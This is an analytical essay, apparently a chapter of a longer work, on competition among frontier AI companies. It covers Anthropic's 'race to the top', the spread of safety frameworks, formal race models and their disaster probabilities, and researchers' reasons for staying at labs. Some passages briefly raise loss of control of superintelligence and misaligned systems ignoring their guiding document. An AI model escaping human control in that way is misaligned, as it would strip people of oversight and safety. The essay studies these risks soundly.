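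Amodei says that in a "race to the top", Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes its rivals to adopt it. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before somebody builds the unsafe kind. OpenAI's founders had a similar idea. In January 2018, Brockman wanted OpenAI to keep other AI developers "honest and open via leading by example".

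Amodei gives hiring as his main example. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is plausible, since frontier companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But he doesn't say which practices spread this way, and only the other companies know why they changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the mechanism, but he points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may cite Anthropic's safety practices to fit in there. That could give rival companies a false idea of how much recruits care about safety.

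Amodei also admits "a real tension" in the race to the top. The strategy works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic has handled this imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy overall. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

The footnote weakens the case for being in front. If Anthropic could spread most of the same practices from second place, leading adds only the rest of s, and that has to justify all the extra acceleration. Mowshowitz makes much the same point, and adds that Anthropic is running two races and drawing its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, which would make the exchange a bad one. Someone who thinks Anthropic's safeguards are nearly good enough would see the exchange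 more favourably.

Anthropic hasn't always been as relaxed about being in second place. Nathan Calvin, who criticised the company over a leaked draft of an AI bill, listed actions by the company that seemed at odds with its mission. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list includes deals for $500 billion in computing power and the comment "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money, including refusing to sell to companies based in China and aggressively filtering requests about biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of them.

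### What rivals copied, and what they didn't

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, which are published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic (2026), in a review of its own policy, says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months, and that the frameworks informed laws in California, New York and the European Union.

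Many companies promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would write such a framework, so some would probably have done it without Anthropic's example. Still, it is easier for governments to ask for something that already exists, so Anthropic deserves some of the credit. Some companies also introduced filters for requests about biological weapons, similar to the ones Anthropic had built. The filters matter more than the frameworks because they change what a user can get from a model.

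Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. It openly acknowledges that this failed. It often couldn't tell whether a model had reached such a capability. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models appear before such trials finish. Governments also moved slowly and gave more weight to competitiveness.

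In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, arguing that the strictest requirements might be impossible for any single company to meet. GovAI prefers honesty about such limits to promises nobody will keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Rivals that copy Anthropic when it tightens its rules may also copy it when it loosens them, in which case s could shrink or even become negative.

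The proposal for independent evaluators spread fastest. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in September 2026, and within days Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. By December, Mowshowitz thought the companies were doing good things but not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

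Other costly positions didn't spread. Anthropic supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting them. Anthropic also withheld its first Claude model from the public in 2022, but other companies still released their models, and Anthropic began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

Rivals have mostly copied practices that let them keep building at about the same speed. Writing a framework or filtering a narrow class of requests costs relatively little, and Anthropic calls the cost of its own safeguards at that level reasonable. The race to the top is probably real, but it has had the least effect where safety would require a company to slow down or reveal secrets. How much it reduces the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the measures rivals have copied are the ones that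 matter, which nobody knows yet.

### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

The founding histories give reason to doubt the third premise. Altman, Musk, and Anthropic's founders all thought the world would be safer with them in charge than with the existing leader. They could all have been right, if each new company was more careful than the last. But a founder who was mistaken would have felt just as sure, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from a founder's confidence.

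Good intentions may not last either. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, complained in his notes on *Core views* that Anthropic said nothing about the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face enormous pressure to accelerate. In their 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't objected sooner to giving Musk so much control.

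Founders can answer this by pointing to what they have done. Amodei's list of expensive choices is better evidence than a mission statement, and Mowshowitz, a persistent critic, thinks Anthropic has a relatively strong safety culture. So r_c may well be lower than r_o. But Mowshowitz also thinks that culture is inadequate, and even the most careful company in the industry could reduce the risk by much less than ten percentage points.

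### The unilateralist's curse

Even founders with no selfish motives can produce too many companies. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who want only the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. The paper shows that if each acts on their own judgment, the action will happen more often than is best.

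Suppose that founding an AGI company would be slightly harmful, and that ten well-meaning groups independently consider doing it. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Even if nine groups judge correctly and do nothing, the tenth can still act. The group that acts is also likely to be the one that most overestimates the benefits.

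Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to discourage people from acting alone in such cases. If the ten groups had agreed to go ahead only when most of them were in favour, the chance of a mistake would have been around 0.01%. This assumes their errors are independent. AI founders often know one another and read the same books, so requiring a majority of them to agree would give much less protection.

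In January 2016, a month after OpenAI launched, a correspondent whose name is redacted emailed Musk, one of its founders, to warn that its approach "may increase the risk to the world". The email linked to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander imagined a cheap atomic bomb that usually explodes on the workbench if its maker gets anything wrong, and leaders who send the instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise it. Similarly, sharing AI research widely might spread power, but it would also give more people the chance to make a fatal mistake.

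Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered, "Yup." The exchange took less than an hour and dealt with openness, not whether OpenAI should exist. They may have discussed that elsewhere, but nobody in these emails answered the correspondent's broader worry.

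The curse applies less clearly to Anthropic. By 2021 DeepMind and OpenAI were already competing, so staying out couldn't have prevented a race. Anthropic's founders were deciding whether to add another competitor, which may do less harm than adding the first. But each later founder can make this argument with more justification than the one before, and the number of competitors keeps growing.

### Does believing that AGI is inevitable make it so?

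Altman decided in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, but his own project could still have been stopped. If enough capable people start companies because they expect AGI anyway, their companies bring it about. They also draw in money. Musk insisted that OpenAI announce a $1 billion funding commitment because a much smaller sum would look hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's spending.

Amodei uses a similar argument against pessimists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Mowshowitz reads the same essay as saying flatly that others will go ahead with powerful AI regardless. By the same reasoning, the belief that the race can't be stopped might also be self-fulfilling.

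The founders can reasonably reply that one company staying out is different from every company staying out. If Anthropic closed in 2026, OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers would continue. A single company therefore has much better grounds than the world as a whole for assuming that somebody will build AGI. That assumption can justify taking part in a race that already exists, but it gives no reason to oppose an agreement that would stop everyone.

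Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AGI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would, his case depends on the race with authoritarian states; otherwise, he is building AGI mainly because he thinks it is worth building, and only partly to build it before they do.

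The 2023 forum post asked companies to say openly that they wished they didn't have to build AGI, and to name specific, verifiable developments that would lead them to consider stopping. One reader doubted that the companies wished this. OpenAI's Charter contains a conditional promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out. Until a company names the evidence that would change its mind, its leaders can give the same reason for continuing however dangerous the technology turns out to be.

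## Why does no company want to slow down alone?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and uses an economic model to examine why coordination is so hard. One reason is that a company that slows down may lose to a less careful rival. A company also bears only a tiny share of the harm from a disaster, so it would take too many risks even if it had no rivals.

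### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works, regardless of the losers' precautions.

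A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds the other team winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − D. Its AI would then work with probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. So the laggard gains by overtaking if:

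s − D > (1 − e)s

This simplifies to s > D/e. A leader that wants to stay in front can therefore afford safety of at most:

**s = D/e** (or 1, if D/e is more than 1)

For example, suppose D = 0.2 and e = 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the laggard would expect 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from losing, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.4, the laggard would expect 0.2 either way and have no reason to overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the teams minded losing half as much (e = 0.25), the leader could raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

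Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and with more than two teams, D is the gap between the first and the second. The laggard never wins, but it is close enough to make the leader cut its safety. Both teams also do worse than they could. In the first example, the leader expects 0.4 and the laggard 0.2, whereas they would get 1 and 0.5 if both chose total safety. But the laggard could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8 instead of 0.5.

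Anthropic's policy now similarly depends on its lead over competitors. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the company promises to delay developing a dangerous model as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more and skimping on safety gains a team relatively little. Armstrong and colleagues work out the risk when teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, including their own. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

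| Teams | Enmity (e) | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The gap between them averages a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

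Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Cutting safety would often gain such a team nothing, because it would have won or lost anyway, whereas a team that knows a rival is just behind it can see that a cut would decide the race. More knowledge doesn't always increase the danger, though the paper's abstract says it does. In the bottom two rows of the table, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than those that know only their own, as the paper later acknowledges.

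In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described real teams as effectively ignorant even of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies can now partly predict how much better a larger AI system will perform, and in the paper's model of the race, that knowledge increases the danger.

### Who bears the cost of a disaster

An externality is a harm that a decision causes to people who didn't make it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the externality from two other pressures to move fast, competition with rivals and the ordinary preference for profits sooner rather than later. The externality would put pressure on even a company with no rivals.

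Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering releasing a system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The company would lose all its value if that happened, so its expected loss is $10 billion. If releasing the system early would add $50 billion to the company's value, owners who cared only about that value would want to go ahead.

The expected loss to everyone is far larger. At $10 million a life, a typical figure for a 40-year-old American, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, and 1% of that is $800 trillion, or 80,000 times the company's expected loss. The value per life would be lower in poorer countries, but even at $100,000 a life the expected loss would be $8 trillion, or 800 times the company's. Neither figure includes people who haven't been born yet.

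Executives would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but each executive counts his own life, not everyone's. If his life is valued at $10 million, a 1% chance of death is an expected loss of $100,000, which is very little compared with a founder's shares. Even if 1,000 senior people each valued their own lives and their families' at $1 billion, this would add only $10 billion to the company's expected loss. The company's total expected loss would still be one forty-thousandth of the expected loss to everyone. Executives may also care about strangers, and many say they do, but that restraint comes from conscience rather than self-interest.

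The race model already accounts for this objection. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm in the model gets a payoff of zero after a disaster, including the firm that caused it. The leader in the first example accepts a 60% chance of destroying itself because the alternative is to let its rival win.

Other industries have ways to hold companies accountable for the harm they cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of drug makers, which compete fiercely but rarely by cutting safety. Regulators must approve their products, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer drugs with a good record. AI companies face much weaker versions of all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against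 the worst outcomes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth and nobody would be alive to sue after human extinction.

### How much risk would a society accept?

A society that considered everyone's welfare might still accept some risk, because AI could make people much richer and help them live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk would be worth taking for those gains. His model has no externality, because a planner weighs everyone's welfare.

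In the first version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a risk of extinction each year. The planner should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the annual risk. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If the annual risk is 1%, this ratio is 10, so AI is worth starting. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, and the planner should stop immediately.

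With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the best time to stop depends on how much people benefit from getting richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, which economists call log utility, the planner should continue for 40 years. Consumption would then rise 55-fold, but humanity would have a one-in-three chance of dying out. If the benefit of extra consumption falls off more quickly, so that welfare approaches a ceiling, the planner should stop after four and a half years. People would be 57% richer, and the total risk of extinction would be 4%.

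In the second version, society takes the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest extinction risk that would be worth taking. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and γ = 1 is log utility.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
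| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth, because people are already close to the most well-being that wealth can provide. Longer lives justify much more risk. When γ is 2, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. As a rough comparison, the median AI researcher's estimate of 10%, which covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction, would be far too high if AI only made people richer, but acceptable if it also doubled their lifespans.

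Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, since there is more to lose. If lifespans double, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all those future people would live longer too. Hardly anyone would want a government to take a 91% risk of extinction, so this result may reflect the planner's way of adding up welfare more than it reflects anything about AI.

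Jones says he made up the annual risks and isn't trying to settle whether to shut AI down. His model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree. It also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. A planner could accept a 4% risk today and still prefer to wait five years for a 1% risk, but a company in a race may feel it can't wait.

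Jones's reasoning also suggests that rich people should be more cautious than poor people, because extra money does less for them. The billionaires who run AI companies should be very cautious. If they aren't, they may want power or fear what a rival would do, but a desire to consume more is unlikely to be the reason.

### Would a greater danger slow the race?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that companies wouldn't stop, however great the danger, if the catastrophe would hit all of them equally. In a simplified example, the first company to deploy AGI wins a prize worth 100 and the second gets nothing. Whichever company deploys it, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each company 1,000.

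Going first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. Coming second is worth −200, because the second company still suffers the catastrophe. So each company tries to go first, although both expect to lose and would be better off if nobody deployed. If the loss from the catastrophe were 10,000, the figures would be −1,920 and −2,000, and going first would still be better by 80, because the expected loss from the catastrophe is the same in either position. Tan calls the conditions in which companies deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

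The catastrophe cancels out only if someone will certainly deploy AGI and the risk is the same whoever does. Suppose the company thinks its rival's system has only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its expected loss from coming second is then 100, less than the 120 it expects to lose by going first, so it should let the rival win. If it thinks the rival's risk is 25%, it expects to lose 250 by coming second and has more reason to race. A worse catastrophe would strengthen the reason to yield in the first case and the reason to race in the second. So people who believe they would be more careful than their rivals, as the founders did, can become more eager to build AGI as they become more afraid of it.

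In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company can reduce the danger by holding back. In *Racing to Ruin*, the risk comes from advancing the technology and ends when both firms stop. Each firm continues as long as another step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time. In one example, firms that always split the market evenly stop once the hazard rate reaches 0.3. If each firm's share depends on how far ahead it is, they may continue until the rate reaches 0.8.

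In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms stop in time only if each can quickly see that the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. Knowing more about a rival is therefore good in this model, because a firm can respond when its rival stops. It was mostly bad in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose once and can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice.

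A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can pause while safety research catches up and then start again. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of those compared. If it is moderate, the firms may either race or hold back, and if it is high, only restraint is stable. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so a large enough danger can restrain even selfish companies.

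Tan reaches a different conclusion because he assumes that AGI is coming whatever one company does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can lower the risk by pausing, since its capability determines the danger. Tan's assumption may fit real companies better when several are almost level, because if one paused, another would soon take the lead.

Adding firms makes the problem worse in the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, as in Tan's suicide region.

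*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from real people, who chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Their choices depended partly on what the opponent had just done, and participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This fits the idea that those who are behind make a race dangerous, although the participants had much less at stake than a company does.

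### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Some critics argue that racing is a mistake even for a racer who cares only about itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this case about countries. The argument for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they imply three dangers:

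1. **War.** If China expected an American superintelligence to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might attack the data centres first. The US could avoid this risk if China hadn't noticed the project, but then it would have no rival to beat. Secrecy is unlikely to work at this scale, and if China held back because it expected to win, the race would be too close for the US to afford much caution.
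2. **Loss of control.** Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if capabilities jump very suddenly, because otherwise other countries would catch up. A sudden jump also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.
3. **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of a system that could defeat any army could also overpower their own government. The US might win the race and lose the democracy it had set out to defend.

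Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would race only if it expected the other to race. This is a good reason to seek an agreement, but a weaker reason to stop alone. In one of their examples, the US believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If the US thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction, it goes ahead. That assumption is the same as setting e to 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

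*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Treating the 20% in the example as fixed may therefore be too simple, because China's decision could depend on what the US does. If an American project made a Chinese one much more likely, the US would face both risks at once.

The first danger, an attack on data centres, applies to companies mainly if governments start to treat them as national projects. The second, losing control of the AI, applies to them directly. A company that thinks the winner will take everything probably expects capabilities to jump suddenly, so it should be especially worried about losing control.

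Coming first may also be worth less than the companies think. According to a critique published by Lawfare, competition in AI has no finish line and rivals quickly copy each other's advances, so a company that races ahead often speeds up its rivals too. AI products also have few network effects, meaning they don't become much more useful as more people use them, so an early leader will find it hard to keep its market. If this is right, a company loses little by coming second and has less reason to cut corners. But companies act on what they believe, and Altman and Musk thought it mattered enormously who built AGI first.

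### Where the models fail

All these models are simplified. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. Some safety work slows a team much less, because an AI system that reliably does what people ask is also a better product. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the laggard would have to cut its safety twice as much to overtake, and the leader could maintain a safety level of 2D/e. In the first example, this raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. If safety didn't reduce speed at all, the leader would have no reason to cut it.

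Safety can also help sales. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut back its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. This seems to fit the race model, since a less restrictive rival took the business. But Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios.

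Those customers were reacting to a public dispute that was easy to understand, but they couldn't have judged whether Anthropic had tested a model well enough to rule out a rare catastrophe. Competition may therefore encourage the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as reliability and privacy, but do little to encourage the kind that Hubinger and Coxon worry about.

Some failures mainly hurt the company responsible. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that developers who skip precautions move faster and save money but bear the risk themselves. That assumption fits a faulty chatbot that drives away customers better than it fits extinction. A company can have good reasons to prevent failures that would drive away its customers and still invest too little in preventing extinction.

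The simple result of D/e also requires both teams to know exactly how far apart they are. Real companies test powerful models privately before releasing them, so a rival may be further ahead than it appears. This uncertainty could make a real race either safer or more dangerous. In the 2013 model, uncertainty usually makes teams safer, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

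*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, but can also make them wait for a rival to deploy first so they can learn from its mistakes. Waiting works when the mistakes are survivable. A company worried about extinction gains nothing by letting a rival go first unless it expects the rival to be at least as careful.

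## How do individual researchers justify staying?

Shortly before joining Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), in which he put the chance that companies like Anthropic are building something that will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He had spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the dangers of advanced AI. At Anthropic he would help design the document that sets out the character and behaviour of its model, Claude.

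Carlsmith says in the essay that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence and that Anthropic could play an important part in human extinction. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try building it. One reader said the essay fully justifies not working at Anthropic but then reaches the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith just weighs the objections and comes to a different answer.

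Carlsmith needs to show only that his own work at Anthropic would help, which is less than the company's founders had to show. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like, and he says that wouldn't settle whether he should work there. He accepts that most employees strengthen whatever their company is already doing, so anyone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm unless their particular job counteracts it.

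Capability researchers rarely explain themselves in this much detail, but some of their reasons are the same.

### The benefits are worth the risk

A researcher who expects AI to cure diseases and make people richer, and who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, has little to justify. If Coxon and the employee who described colleagues as having no strong beliefs are right, many people at OpenAI may hold this view or may not have thought about it much.

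Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify building superintelligence, because people could have them later, once researchers know how to build it more safely. He thinks this probably holds even for someone entirely selfish.

Whether someone who hopes to live to see the benefits of AI should want to hurry depends on their age. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that waiting five years would cut the risk of a fatal AI disaster from 10% to 5%. A 40-year-old American has about a 1% chance of dying of something else in that time, so waiting raises her chance of living to see the benefits from 90% to about 94%. An 80-year-old might have a 30% chance of dying before then and could reasonably prefer to hurry, but few AI researchers are that old.

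The best reply is that if one researcher turns down a job, the others carry on, and the five years of extra safety work never happen. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it instead. He adds that people can misuse this argument, for example when they mainly want to be "part of the action".

### Someone else would take the job

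In 2023, after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. This argument has some merit, because the effect of taking a job depends on what would have happened otherwise, and a company that loses one good engineer can often hire another.

Suppose an engineer would do 100 units of capability work a year, and the next candidate would do 95. If the company would certainly hire the next candidate without her, she adds only 5 units by taking the job. But if there is a 30% chance the job would stay empty, the company could expect 66.5 units without her (0.7 × 95), so she adds 33.5.

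The same calculation applies to someone whose job is to find dangerous flaws in a model before its release. An unusually careful person might find 80 out of 100 flaws, and a typical person 50.

| Job | You | Next candidate | Your effect if the job is always filled | Your effect if it has a 30% chance of staying empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability engineer | 100 units | 95 units | 5 | 33.5 |
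| Safety researcher with a typical runner-up | 80 flaws | 50 flaws | 30 | 45 |
| Safety researcher with a careful runner-up | 80 flaws | 78 flaws | 2 | 25.4 |

The last row is a problem for anyone who uses replaceability as an excuse. If plenty of good people want the job, a capability engineer does little harm by taking it, but a safety researcher also does little good. Researchers can only claim both that the harm would happen anyway and that the good wouldn't if they are about as skilled as the runner-up but much more careful. Some probably are, and they should be able to name something they do that the runner-up wouldn't.

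In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024), the career adviser 80,000 Hours doubts that even people in capability jobs can excuse their work by saying someone else would do it. A company usually offers a job first to the person it expects to do it best, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talent. If the person who would otherwise have been hired joins a rival instead, the industry as a whole still gains nearly a full engineer.

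A related excuse is that one person makes little difference. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so one more researcher increases the total by only 1/6,000. But a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be large. If the whole field's haste added three percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, an equal share of that would be about 40,000 expected deaths per researcher. The adviser was arguing that the experience would help someone do more for safety later, and a small contribution to safety could also matter a lot, since cutting the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives in expectation. So the small size of one researcher's share can't tell us whether staying is justified unless we know whether the good or the harm is larger.

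Some people think replaceability is irrelevant. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic man will take it. Williams objected to how quickly utilitarians conclude that George should accept, because their reasoning treats his convictions as just one more consequence to add up. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it. Carlsmith has the intuition that some people he knows, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic, are right to work where they do, even if their companies turn out to be harmful overall, though he doesn't try to work out the ethics in full.

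Replaceability also depends on how many researchers leave. A company can replace one worried researcher with the next candidate, but to replace a thousand it has to go much further down its list of candidates. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which printed Coxon's thread in Turkish, he asked researchers whether they should put their heads down and say "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to demand different conditions.

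Carlsmith considers a version of this argument, in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma that everyone should agree to avoid. He replies that some competitors say they would keep racing whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic can't influence them by acting as it wishes everyone would. This is a good reason for Anthropic not to shut down alone, but a weaker objection to collective action by employees. If enough employees refused to continue, they could slow several companies at once, including some whose leaders want to keep racing.

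### Safety research needs frontier models

80,000 Hours notes that a safety researcher inside a frontier company may have access to stronger models, more computing power and better information than anyone outside. Some work is also hard to do elsewhere. For example, only Anthropic can train Claude to follow the document that describes its character, though outsiders can criticise it. Carlsmith had written about frontier AI from a distance for years and wanted to find out what his ideas were missing in practice.

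He raises a strong objection to his own job. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that don't follow such a document, in which case improving it would do little. Writing "do not take over the world" is easy, but nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system follow that instruction.

Carlsmith gives this some weight, but replies that a system could also cause a catastrophe by following bad instructions, as King Midas suffered by getting exactly what he asked for. He adds that many cases fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience, and that the document could matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also thinks his background suits the work. These answers are reasonable, but they mean his job addresses only part of the risk he worries about most.

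The need for access can't justify every job at these companies. A pretraining researcher can't use it to justify making models more capable, unless safety researchers need stronger models than they already have. Some good safety work doesn't require access at all. 80,000 Hours recommends several organisations outside the companies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profits METR and Redwood Research.

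Coxon objected that trying to rush alignment should require extraordinary confidence that there is no better path. A researcher who joins a company to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives is betting both that they can do it in time and that working on it there is better than trying to get more time.

### Insiders can influence the company

Carlsmith lists useful things a frontier company can do, such as sharing safety research, demonstrating frightening behaviour in its models and supporting regulation. An employee can help with all of these. But he is wary of hopeful stories in which Anthropic does them at a significant, and especially a crippling, cost to its business.

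This caveat matters because the decisions that would reduce the risk most may be expensive. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked what conditions would make dropping out the right choice, which he doesn't specify in the essay.

80,000 Hours says the hope of changing a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join it. Complaints often make no difference and can backfire, and someone who argues badly for caution may convince colleagues that the case for it is weak. It also thinks criticism is much more effective from a high performer. A capability researcher may therefore have to be very good at the harmful part of the job before anyone listens to their concerns about it. Even with senior members, OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly didn't get the 20% of the company's computing power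 that it had been publicly promised.

A more optimistic commenter in a 2024 forum discussion argued that one persuasive person who keeps saying that AI could kill everyone can shift what a whole company believes, since people in an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs. He thought a worried engineer might even do more good than a safety researcher, because colleagues can easily dismiss someone whose job is to worry.

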